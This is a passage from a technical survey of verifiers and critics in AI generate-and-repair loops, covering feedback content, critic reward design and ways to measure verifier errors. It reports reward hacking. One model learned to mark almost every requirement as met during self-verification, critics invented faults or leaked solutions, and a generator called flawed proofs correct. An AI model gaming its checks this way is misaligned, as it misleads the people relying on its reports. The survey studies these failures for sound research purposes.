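*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured the same effect in agents that call software tools. For all six small models tested, recording a failed call and its error message in the transcript made the model more likely to write exactly the same call again. Most of the effect came from the text of the call itself. On one benchmark, the error message made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it had to repeat the tool's name. On another, a Python error report made the model slightly less likely to repeat its failed program, so these models can sometimes use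 an error message.

Feedback can therefore be useful even when the repair loop is not. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) showed this in an experiment on formal proofs, with the proof checker Lean as the verifier. Li and Li gave two models four attempts at each theorem and varied what the prompt contained besides the theorem and a request for a proof.

| Added to the prompt | Solved by Qwen3.6-27B (of 167) | Solved by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (of 137) |
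|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 45 | 34 |
| Failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Error message without the proof | 41 | 30 |

For Qwen, the error message more than doubled the number of successful repairs. Its content mattered, since messages from other problems led to only 26 or 27 solutions. But the correct message only made up for the harm done by including the failed proof in the prompt. Most of the recovery came from 50 failed proofs written in outdated Lean 3 syntax, where the message identified a simple, specific fault. DeepSeek-Prover showed no recovery. When its prompt contained the failed proof without an error message, it copied that proof exactly in 61% of samples.

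Repair still did worse than fresh attempts in longer loops. In runs of up to 64 attempts on 11 problems, Qwen succeeded 44.5% of the time when given its failed proofs and error messages and 62.8% of the time with fresh attempts, though the size of that gap is very uncertain with so few problems. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded 24.5% of the time with repair and 75.3% with fresh attempts. Each repair attempt also used more than 9,000 input tokens on average, compared with fewer than 150 for a fresh one.

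These results may not carry over to the strongest models. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five independent attempts with five attempts in a feedback loop, using 16 frontier models across seven benchmarks. On the benchmark for reasoning with specialist knowledge, independent attempts solved at most about 14% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% with feedback. Independent attempts can help little when the generator almost never succeeds without feedback. However, the feedback in these tests could draw on the grading criteria.

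Models also differ in how well they use feedback, which ordinary scores don't measure. On the programming benchmark HumanEval Pro, the gap between the best and worst models was 10.8 points with independent attempts and 51.7 points when they saw details of the failed tests. Yen and colleagues simulated a developer using ten trial tasks to choose a generator for a five-attempt loop. When the developer chose the model with the best score on independent attempts, it solved 70.8% of new tasks in the loop. Choosing the model with the best score after three attempts with feedback raised this to 96.8%, at a lower testing cost.

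### Giving a concrete counterexample

A verifier that can't list acceptable answers can often still produce a counterexample, a case where the answer fails. For a regular expression (a pattern that selects text), this might be a string that the pattern should match but doesn't. *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026) compared several kinds of feedback on 30 regular-expression tasks. Within four turns, the model solved 27 with counterexamples, 8 with a general request to correct itself and 7 with only an error. Without feedback, it solved 5.

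*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) found a similar pattern with a logic solver that checked answers about what a machine must do. Adding a counterexample to the list of violated requirements raised accuracy by 18.5 points. The counterexample gives the generator a case to trace through, so it doesn't have to work out from the rule alone how its answer broke it.

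Verma's test output was also a counterexample, since it gave the failing input, the expected result and the actual one, but it produced no measurable improvement. The results probably differ because the regular expressions came from a more capable model and were already closer to correct. They passed 71% of their test cases on the first try, so many needed only a small change. A small model whose program takes the wrong approach may need to start again.

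### Good decisions and good advice

So far, the verifiers have mostly been programs that reliably recognise a failure. In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) studied a task where no such program exists. The generator had to edit existing drawings written in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in code, for example by removing the teeth from a shark. The verifier returned a score and written feedback for up to five rounds, and the loop stopped early only if the edit got full marks. Reux and colleagues ran 100 edits three times with each of 20 pairs of generator and verifier. Eight people rated the results, 3,907 distinct items in all.

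The best verifier, Gemini 3 Flash checking its own edits from both code and images, reached an F1 of 0.815. It accepted 95% of the perfect edits, but 29% of the edits it accepted were not perfect. Accepting an imperfect edit ends the loop early, so the generator never receives further feedback, however good that feedback would have been. Qwen3-VL-30B was much worse at checking its own work, and about 70% of the edits it accepted were imperfect.

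The two models benefited from different kinds of verifier feedback. When Qwen was the generator, 20 to 24 of its 100 edits were perfect at first, and 33 to 36 were perfect after feedback from Gemini. Cruder signals raised the count to 28 to 30. One of these came from a fake verifier that always said the edit was missing and asked for it again. Perhaps half of the gain from Gemini's feedback therefore came just from trying again.

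Gemini started at about 75 perfect edits and gained at most five from written feedback. The fake verifier lowered its score, because unnecessary revision can damage a correct answer. Gemini's best result, 85, came from a verifier that gave no advice, only an accurate score. That verifier compared each drawing with ones that people had marked as perfect, so it had a kind of answer key. The result is a good measure of how much wrong decisions lower a strong generator's score, but not of what a deployed verifier could achieve.

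Reux and colleagues recommend measuring a checker's decisions separately from its advice, since a model can be good at one and poor at the other. A weak generator mainly needs a good critic, while a strong one mainly needs a verifier that stops at the right time. F1 and J measure only the decisions, so to measure the advice, a developer has to run the loop and count how many rejected answers the generator then fixes.

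*Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, because it kept the verifier the same and changed only its message. For each room layout task, a language model wrote 50 short programs with checks such as whether the chairs face the table. A weighted vote of the more reliable programs decided whether to accept the layout. Binary feedback contained the rejected layout and the word "False". Detailed feedback added the reasons from the programs that had voted against the layout, starting with the most reliable. One person judged 25 layouts from each method on five tasks.

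| Method | Layouts that passed human review | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 23.4% | – |
| Vision-model judge with written feedback | 40.8% | 2.87 |
| Voting programs, binary feedback | 65.6% | 6.37 |
| Voting programs, detailed feedback | 89.6% | 2.21 |

Detailed feedback produced better layouts than binary feedback in about a third as many rounds. Binary feedback did better on one task, 100% to 84%, but used all ten permitted rounds every time. The vision-model judge also explained its rejections, but its feedback led to worse layouts than the better verifier's one-word replies. Reliable decisions seem more useful than detailed explanations from an unreliable judge.

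### What a written critique should contain

Reux and colleagues also read 138 revisions to see what kind of feedback came before a perfect edit. That feedback usually located the fault precisely, explained what to change, covered every fault and stayed tied to the original request. Correct but vague feedback often led to no visible change, with Qwen only reformatting the code or adding a comment. The researchers could see how each revision turned out, so these traits are a sensible checklist for a critic's prompt but not proven causes of perfect edits.

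*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) supports the second item with experiments on deliberately damaged answers. Feedback that explained how to fix the damage resolved about 9% to 32% more cases than revision without feedback. Feedback that named the problem resolved 6% to 17% more, and feedback that said only that a problem existed resolved 3% to 10% more. The smaller model benefited most, as in the TikZ study.

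A critic can explain the fault, prescribe an edit, or both. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a score, a reason and a suggested edit before rewriting the answer. One suggestion was to insert, just before the conclusion, a step that applies a missing constraint. They then retrained a four-billion-parameter version without some of these parts.

| What the model writes before the new answer | Answers improved |
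|---|---|
| Score, reason and suggestion | 73.5% |
| Score and suggestion | 60.5% |
| Score and reason | 61.6% |
| Nothing | 62.4% |

Giving only a reason or only a suggestion did no better than giving neither, but giving both added 11 points. This is plausible, since the generator can easily misapply a suggestion without knowing the reason for it, and has to work out the edit itself if it gets only a reason. But the same model wrote both the feedback and the new answer, so the result may apply more to planning a rewrite than to advising another model. GPT-5 wrote the training examples and also judged the improvements. Ministral 3, a 14-billion-parameter model, improved 73.8% of answers without this training, so the result may matter mainly for small models.

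*Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models often fail to take in outside feedback fully, even when it is good, and that changing how they sample their answers helped only modestly. The paper rules out overconfidence and familiarity with the data as explanations but does not find the cause. Developers can improve a critic by training it on whether its advice leads to successful revisions and by giving it better information. In the tests by Yen and colleagues, critics that saw the grading rubric helped models repair far more of the failed requirements than critics that did not.

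## How critics are trained to find real errors

Suppose a proof has a gap in step 3, but a critic rejects it for a nonexistent mistake in step 5. The critic reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. This does no harm in a pipeline that only filters answers, but in a repair loop the generator would rewrite step 5 and leave the gap in step 3.

Reinforcement learning can encourage this because it makes high-scoring critiques more likely, and if the score depends only on the verdict, the critique that blames step 5 gets full marks. Rewarding only the verdict can also teach a critic to reject everything. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Critique to Verify* that a maths verifier tended to do this when it was trained mostly on wrong solutions. Balancing correct and wrong solutions in the training data fixes that, but the critic can still invent faults in the wrong solutions.

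### CriticGPT and the cost of longer critiques

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 that helps people review code, sometimes reported errors that did not exist. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used its scores to train the critic. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

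CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT but still far more than human reviewers. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include the real bug, but also a false or trivial complaint. To control this tradeoff, the system searched through 28 candidate critiques for the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but invent more. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting was best. Their critic, CriticGPT, wrote for people, who often deleted some of its comments. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. Invented errors probably do more damage in an automatic repair loop, because the generator may act on a false complaint.

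### How DeepSeekMath-V2 checks the critic's complaints

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from DeepSeek that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A proof checker such as Lean can't read these proofs, and they often have no final answer to compare with a key, so the training relies on a language-model verifier. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any issues, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or missing details, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

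To train it, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. If the mathematicians gave a proof the score s and the verifier gave it s′, the verifier earned:

score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

The verifier received no reward if its output did not follow the required format. This reward has the flaw described above, because a verifier that gives a bad proof the right score gets the full reward even if the issues it lists don't exist.

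Shao and colleagues therefore added a second model, which they call a meta-verifier. Mathematicians rated the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their ratings. It checks whether each reported issue is real and whether the issues justify the score. Its rating is 0 if every reported issue is false and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, the rating is 1, or 0.5 if the score doesn't fit the issues or the wording is inaccurate. The verifier's reward then became:

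verifier reward = format × score reward × meta-verifier's rating

Because the terms multiply, a right score can't make up for invented issues. Suppose the mathematicians gave a proof 0.5 because of the gap in step 3, and the verifier's output is in the right format:

| Verifier's analysis | Score reward | Meta-verifier's rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the gap and gives 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
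| Finds the gap, invents a second fault and gives 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Invents a fault in step 5 and gives 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds nothing and gives 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last analysis gets a rating of 1 because the meta-verifier is instructed to ignore missed errors, even obvious ones. A missed error therefore lowers the verifier's reward only if it changes the score. A verifier that finds only one of a proof's three fatal errors and gives a score of 0 earns the full reward, and finding the other two would not increase it. This is acceptable for filtering proofs but unhelpful for repairing them.

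With the meta-verifier in the reward, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs. The accuracy of its scores stayed the same, so a developer who measured only verdicts would have missed the change. However, the same meta-verifier gave these ratings, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning what that model accepts. The starting value of 0.85 suggests that a verifier trained only on scores doesn't invent most of its complaints.

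The trained verifier then provides the reward for the generator. When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded both parts:

generator reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × score reward for the self-assessment × rating of the self-assessment)

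A wrong proof earns a reward of 0.24 if the generator scores it 0 and describes its real flaws, but nothing if the generator rates it correct. A correct proof that the generator also rates correct earns 1. The generator therefore gets the most reward by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by running the verifier many times on each proof and using meta-verifier votes to check any issues it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a valid issue, it received a 1. The remaining proofs went to experts or were left out. This replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well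 with expert judgement. But if every analysis misses a flaw, the flawed proof is labelled correct and the next verifier learns to accept it. The process could therefore reinforce a blind spot, a kind of wrong answer that the verifier always accepts.

With a lot of computing power, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. Shao and colleagues did not compare this generator with one trained without the meta-verifier, so the results don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

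### Rewarding a critique when the revision succeeds

A developer can judge a critique indirectly by giving it to the generator and checking whether the revised answer is right. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) turned to this method in *RefCritic* after ordinary fine-tuning gave disappointing results. They had trained critics to imitate about 10,000 critiques from a stronger model, filtered to keep only those with the right verdict. On the 2025 AIME, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the share of right verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6% for a critic based on Qwen2.5-14B, but the generator's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critics often reached the right verdict through poor reasoning and gave vague advice.

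Even the 80.6% is below the roughly 86% that rejecting every answer would have scored, since only 14.4% of the answers were right.

Tang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

critic reward = verdict reward + λ × refinement reward

The verdict reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The refinement reward applies only when the critic correctly rejects an answer. The generator then writes eight revisions, and the refinement reward is the share that are correct, weighted by λ. With λ at 1, the critic's total reward for a correct rejection is 1.75 if six of the eight revisions are correct and 1 if none are. Because generating revisions takes a lot of compute, Tang and colleagues first trained with λ at 0 for 600 steps, then with λ at 1 for 300 more.

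The table gives the generator's accuracy after one round of critique and revision, with Qwen2.5-14B as both generator and critic.

| Critic's training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.5% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward in both stages | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

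Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone accounted for most of the improvement, and the refinement reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points. With a stronger model, R1-Qwen-14B, the second stage changed the three results by +1.2, −0.7 and −0.1 points. The refinement reward therefore seems to help a weak generator a little and a stronger one hardly at all.

A critic rewarded only for correct verdicts can still learn to find real errors, probably because on hard maths problems it can't reliably get the verdict right without working through the solution, and it often finds the real error on the way. During training, the Qwen critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500. Its F1 on the ProcessBench dataset, which tests whether a critic can find the first wrong step in a solution, rose from 49.7 to 68.0, although nothing in its training data marked where the errors were. Invented faults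 are probably a bigger problem when the critic can guess the verdict from superficial signs.

Most dialogue and summarisation tasks have no correct answer to compare a revision with. For these, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, asked a judge model whether it preferred the revision to the original. For each critique, the generator wrote five revisions, and the critique's reward was the average of their results:

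- 1 if the judge preferred the revision
- 0.5 for a tie
- 0 if the judge preferred the original

The judge compared each pair twice, with the order swapped. Yu and colleagues also trained critics the more traditional way, by asking the judge which of two critiques was better. In tests with GPT-4 as the judge, revisions guided by an untrained Llama-3-8B critic scored 75.8 out of 100 on the same measure. Training on preferences between critiques lowered this to 72.9, while training on the revisions raised it to 84.3. On grade-school maths, which is scored against an answer key, accuracy after revision was 58.1% with the untrained critic, 60.8% with the critic trained on critique preferences and 71.0% with the critic trained on revisions.

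People also compared the two trained critics on 200 answers. They preferred the revision-trained critic's critiques by only 38% to 29.5%, but preferred the resulting revisions by 47.5% to 27%. The other critic wrote thorough analyses with vague suggestions and sometimes misidentified the error. A critique that people like does not necessarily help the generator, which is a reason for caution about rewards based on people's rankings of critiques, like CriticGPT's.

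But a better revision doesn't prove that the critique helped. When Yu and colleagues' generators revised their answers without any critique, the revisions still scored 72.6. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a reward called TAIScore. A judge sees the request, the first answer, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the generator followed it, whether that aspect improved, and whether the result still fits the request. It also gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which becomes the critic's reward. On writing and research tasks, an eight-billion-parameter critic trained this way led to better results than an untrained critic with 120 billion parameters. It also beat critics trained only on the quality of the critique or only on the quality of the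 revision.

Kim and colleagues also found that the value of a critique depends on the generator. A judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the same generator's revisions barely improved on average. Given the same critiques, larger generators followed them more closely and improved more than smaller ones. A critic trained for one generator may therefore need retraining for another.

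### Letting an outside check decide whether the error is real

In *RLAC* (2025), the critic picks out one likely error in the generator's answer, and an outside validator checks it. For a biography, the critic might pick out a date, which the validator compares with Wikipedia. If the date is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0; if it is right, the rewards are swapped. For code, the critic proposes a test that the program is likely to fail. As long as the validator is reliable, the critic gets no reward for inventing an error.

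Checking one suspicious claim takes much less work than checking every claim. The share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B rose from 65.3% to 88.9% after 76,800 checks, while a method that checked every fact reached 86.7% after about 439,000. The gains on code were smaller, with the average score across several benchmarks rising from 55.1 to 56.6. A method that used about 40 times as many test runs scored 55.9.

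The method depends on the validator. When the researchers replaced its decisions with random ones, the share of correct facts for the smaller Qwen3-4B fell slightly below its starting point of 61.9%. The critic also has to keep learning. With a frozen critic, Qwen3-4B reached 82.5%, slightly above the 81.7% with a trained critic, but only by writing less. Its biographies contained an average of 17.8 correct facts, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic and 19.6 before training. On code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the generator learned to avoid the critic's usual tests.

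RLAC does little about missed errors. The critic earns the same reward for a trivial error as for a serious one, and if it picks a correct claim in a faulty answer, the generator still gets full reward. The critic also has to flag a possible error in every answer, so it never learns to judge an answer correct. A pipeline that used this critic after training would still need the validator to decide whether to accept an answer.

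### What each reward leaves unpunished

| What earns the critic its reward | Invented errors | Missed errors | Vague advice | Giving away the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | Unpunished if the answer is wrong anyway | Punished only if the verdict is wrong | Unpunished | Unpunished |
| Right score and real issues (DeepSeekMath-V2) | Punished | Punished only if the score is wrong | Mostly unpunished | Unpunished |
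| Right verdict and correct revisions (RefCritic) | Unpunished if the revisions succeed anyway | Punished if the revisions fail | Punished | Rewarded |
| Revisions that a judge prefers (Yu and colleagues) | Unpunished if the judge still prefers the revisions | Punished if the revisions are no better | Punished | Rewarded |
| One error that a validator confirms (RLAC) | Punished | Unpunished beyond the one named | Not tested | Not tested |

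The last column matters because a critic can earn the refinement reward by solving the problem itself and putting the solution in its feedback. Tang and colleagues removed critiques that might leak the solution from the fine-tuning data, but their reward does not penalize leaks. Leaks may be harmless if only the final answer matters. But a critic that leaks solutions is acting as a second generator, and the developer should check whether using its answers directly would work as well.

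Rewarding correct verdicts may be enough to train a critic that only filters answers, but a critic in a repair loop needs a reward that also covers the content of its feedback. Combining a check that the errors are real with a test of the revised answer would cover most of the gaps in the table. TAIScore comes closest to this, although it relies on a single judge for every part. Any reward based on a judge's preferences also risks teaching the critic to ask for changes that merely please the judge.

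### Training the generator and critic together

A fixed critic becomes less reliable as the generator improves. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier made more and more mistakes as the generator trained. Updating both reduced the verifier's error rate and improved results on all five benchmarks. One model can also do both jobs. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to write solutions and to compare pairs of them, which raised its first-attempt accuracy on code by up to 8.7% over ordinary reinforcement learning.

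When the same model writes and checks answers, its errors in the two roles can be correlated, so the wrong answers it is most likely to write may also be the ones it is most likely to accept. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained Command R7B to follow instructions such as "use exactly three bullet points", with a reward based on the share of requirements that the model's own verdicts marked as met. After 400 steps, its score on IFEval, where a program checks the requirements, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. The model had learned to raise its reward by marking almost every requirement as met instead of writing better answers.

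Other runs help separate the causes. With a frozen copy of the starting model as the verifier, the score neither collapsed nor improved, and was 73.8% after 200 steps. With GPT-OSS-120B as a separate verifier, it reached 84.0%. The collapse therefore seems to come from updating the verifier along with the generator. The lack of progress with the frozen copy could come from shared blind spots, but a seven-billion-parameter model may also be a poor verifier.

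To stabilise the shared model, Dash and colleagues trained it as a verifier on examples with known labels and on those of its own recent answers where repeated verdicts mostly agreed. They also penalised yes votes on answers that had failed the overall check. With eight votes per requirement, the model reached 77.0% after 100 steps. That is better than where it started, but well below the results with a separate verifier, which trained for longer.

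Sharing a model is safer when something outside it decides whether its verdict was right. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, trained models to solve a maths problem and judge their own solution in one reply, with an answer key settling both:

| | Self-check is right | Self-check is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong solution | 0.25 | 0 |

The model can't earn more by approving everything, but the rewards still favour approval. If the model thinks its solution has a probability p of being correct, calling it correct earns p on average, while calling it wrong earns 0.5p + 0.25(1 − p). Approval earns more whenever p is above one-third, so the model does best by approving some solutions that it thinks are probably wrong. Raising the 0.25 to 0.5 would move the threshold to one-half, but it would also increase the reward for wrong solutions. The reward weights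 in DeepSeekMath-V2 already put the threshold at one-half, if proofs are either fully correct or worthless and the self-assessment gets full marks whenever its verdict is right.

Some methods use no outside labels. *CoVerRL* (2026) treats a model's most common answer as correct and uses the same model as a verifier to filter out answers that are consistent but wrong. This can help only where the verifier disagrees with the majority. If both roles make the same mistake, the wrong answer becomes a training label. Because the training reward can keep rising while the verifier gets worse, a developer who trains the two roles together should track the verifier's false acceptance rate on a set of recent answers with independent labels.

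## How reliable verifiers are and how to measure it

A developer measures a verifier's two error rates by running it on answers whose correctness is known but hidden from the verifier. The results depend heavily on which answers are in the test, who labels them and how the developer combines the two rates.

### What a single accuracy figure can hide

Suppose a strong generator answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. Verifier A accepts every answer, while Verifier B accepts 85% of the correct answers and rejects 80% of the wrong ones.

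| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 900 of 1,000 | 845 of 1,000 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct answers rejected | 0 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| J | 0 | 0.65 |
| Precision of accepted answers | 90% | 97.5% |

Verifier A is more accurate, at 90% against 84.5%, even though it does nothing. An obvious safeguard is to compare each verifier with a trivial one that always gives the commoner verdict. Davidson and colleagues build this comparison into their measure:

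corrected score = accuracy − accuracy of always giving the commoner verdict

When 10% of answers are wrong, a verifier needs more than 90% accuracy to score above zero. Verifier A scores zero and B scores −5.5 points, because the formula gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Switching from A to B prevents 80 false acceptances but adds 135 false rejections. The switch is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is at least 1.7 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, which is probably true wherever a rejection only means generating another answer. Developers need both error rates to make this calculation, so a test should report them separately.

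F1 can mislead in the same way. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested verifiers that check whether the references in a paper are real and accurate. On their development set, where 54.2% of references were faulty, DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1% of the faulty ones but also flagged 70.2% of the valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 47.6% but flagged just 5.0% of the valid ones. DeepSeek has the higher F1, 0.727 against 0.627, but flagging every reference would score about 0.70. J puts them the other way round, at 0.21 for DeepSeek and 0.43 for Gemini. (The paper counts a flag as a positive result, so its false-positive rate is the false rejection rate here.)

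Even a good verifier's flags can be mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the faulty references and flagged 15.4% of the valid ones. If 100 of 10,000 submitted references were faulty, it would flag about 91 of them along with about 1,525 valid ones. Only about 6% of its flags would be right, and someone would have to check all of them.

### What belongs in the test set

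A test with only one correct answer per question can't show whether the verifier recognises other correct answers. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit that gave common maths checkers rewrites of the reference answer, such as "0.5" for "1/2". Four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *VerifierBench* to test how well models write verifiers. They gave models 222 tasks meant for AI agents, such as calling tools, changing customer records and fixing code. For each task, the model had to write a program that could judge anyone's attempt, and the researchers ran that program on hidden test cases.

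| Test cases | Number | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 222 | Accept |
| Other valid solutions | 1,344 | Accept |
| Ordinary errors, such as partial solutions and near misses | 2,629 | Reject |
| Attacks, such as fake signs of success | 798 | Reject |

This mix exposes three kinds of useless verifier, which are those that accept everything, those that reject everything and those that accept only the reference solution. The last kind would look perfect if the reference were the only valid solution in the test.

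The wrong answers have to be realistic too. Davidson and colleagues point out that a verifier can easily reject "Banana" as France's capital, while "London" is a harder test. To get faulty references, Kim and colleagues altered real ones, had models invent some, wrote others by hand and collected more from published papers. The collected references usually had several faults each, while the altered ones rarely did, so a test made only by altering good answers may give the wrong error rates. For a pipeline, the best source of wrong answers is the generator that the verifier will check.

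Labels also need checking. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because the official verifiers had defects. In 35 of those, the software counted skipped tests as passes. *Checking the Checkers* cites another study in which 16.4% of supposedly wrong answers turned out to be correct. Measured against those labels, a perfect verifier would seem to have a false acceptance rate of 16.4%. People also sometimes disagree about what counts as wrong, such as when a real paper is cited with the wrong conference. Kim and colleagues found that changing how they scored such cases changed which verifier came first.

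The developer also has to decide how to count missing verdicts. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared several harnesses, the software that runs a model as an agent, by using each to write verifiers with the same model. It measured the verifiers' agreement with the official verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, verifiers written with a harness called pi had the highest kappa on the attempts they judged, 0.671. But they gave no verdict on 67 of the 189 attempts, and counting those as errors cut their kappa to 0.048.

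Other studies use different rules, which makes their error rates hard to compare. Kim and colleagues leave a language model's "uncertain" verdicts out of both rates. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, count an unusable verdict as half an acceptance. For a pipeline, it is sensible to classify a missing verdict by what the pipeline would do next, so a crash that sends the answer back counts as a rejection.

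The test set also needs enough correct answers and enough wrong ones. A verifier that accepts none of 100 wrong answers could still have a false acceptance rate of about 3%.

### Which way verifiers lean

Language models that judge answers often accept too many wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* compares the language-model verifier mentioned earlier with a rule-based checker. The language model accepted 33.6% of wrong MATH-500 answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, but it had the correct final answer to compare with, which most pipelines lack.

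Some verifiers lean clearly towards rejection instead. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, though the wrong answers were artificially corrupted and so may have been easy to spot. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged most of the valid references it checked. The difference may lie in what a judge does when it lacks evidence. A judge reading a coherent solution accepts it if it finds no fault, while a judge asked whether a paper exists may reject one that it doesn't remember. Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases raised the share of faulty references it caught from 83.7% to 96.7%, but it also raised false rejections from 41.1% to 47.8%, because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match.

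Human-written unit tests often let wrong programs through, while tests written by language models tend to reject correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit in which 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution.

VerifierBench gives the strongest evidence that verifiers written by models reject too many valid solutions. The verifiers written by the 19 models accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones.

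| Model that wrote the verifiers | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 0.62 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% | 0.14 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 0.11 |

How often the verifiers accepted valid solutions depended heavily on the type of task. On average, they accepted 79.2% when they only had to check which tools an agent called, 40.2% for code, and 27.7% when they had to check changes to records or other parts of the environment.

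On the tasks involving changes to the environment, the verifiers written by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none of the attacks, but they accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions. Testing only with attacks would not have revealed this low acceptance rate for valid solutions.

### Why generated verifiers reject valid solutions

In the records of nine models, 87.9% to 96.0% of all false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the 222 verifiers rejected everything. A developer with one known correct solution per task could therefore catch most of these failures by checking that the verifier accepts it.

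Yin and colleagues read 16 faulty verifiers and found that each enforced a condition that the task did not contain. For a banking task, the agent wrote a list of permitted tools but left out one that looks up a customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used this tool, so the verifier rejected them all. For a shopping task, the verifier identified office items with a list of keywords that omitted headphones, so it counted two office items instead of three and rejected nine valid solutions.

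The models tested their own verifiers and still missed these faults. In eight of the 16 cases, they tried only solutions that the faulty condition already allowed. In the other eight, they submitted the verifier without ever getting it to accept a complete solution. Because the same model writes the verifier and its tests, both can contain the same mistaken assumption. Yin and colleagues suggest varying something that the task leaves open, such as which file a code fix changes, and checking that the verifier still accepts the solution. They have not yet tested how well this works.

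More reasoning did not help GPT-6 Astra overall. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its overall score by 0.5 points in one harness and lowered it by 1.3 in another. In the first harness, the model used up its allowance of test runs in 77 of 127 tasks at high effort, compared with 4 at low effort.

More information can make a verifier worse. Zhang and colleagues added three things to an ordinary coding harness: a list of the evidence the verifier would receive, a library of 19,603 domain rules, and nine short principles for writing verifiers. One principle is to judge results and ignore details the task leaves open. Another is to make each check as loose as possible while still separating correct answers from wrong ones. The table shows agreement on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

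| What the harness included | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| None of the additions | 0.563 |
| Evidence list and domain rules | 0.250 |
| Evidence list, domain rules and writing principles | 0.787 |

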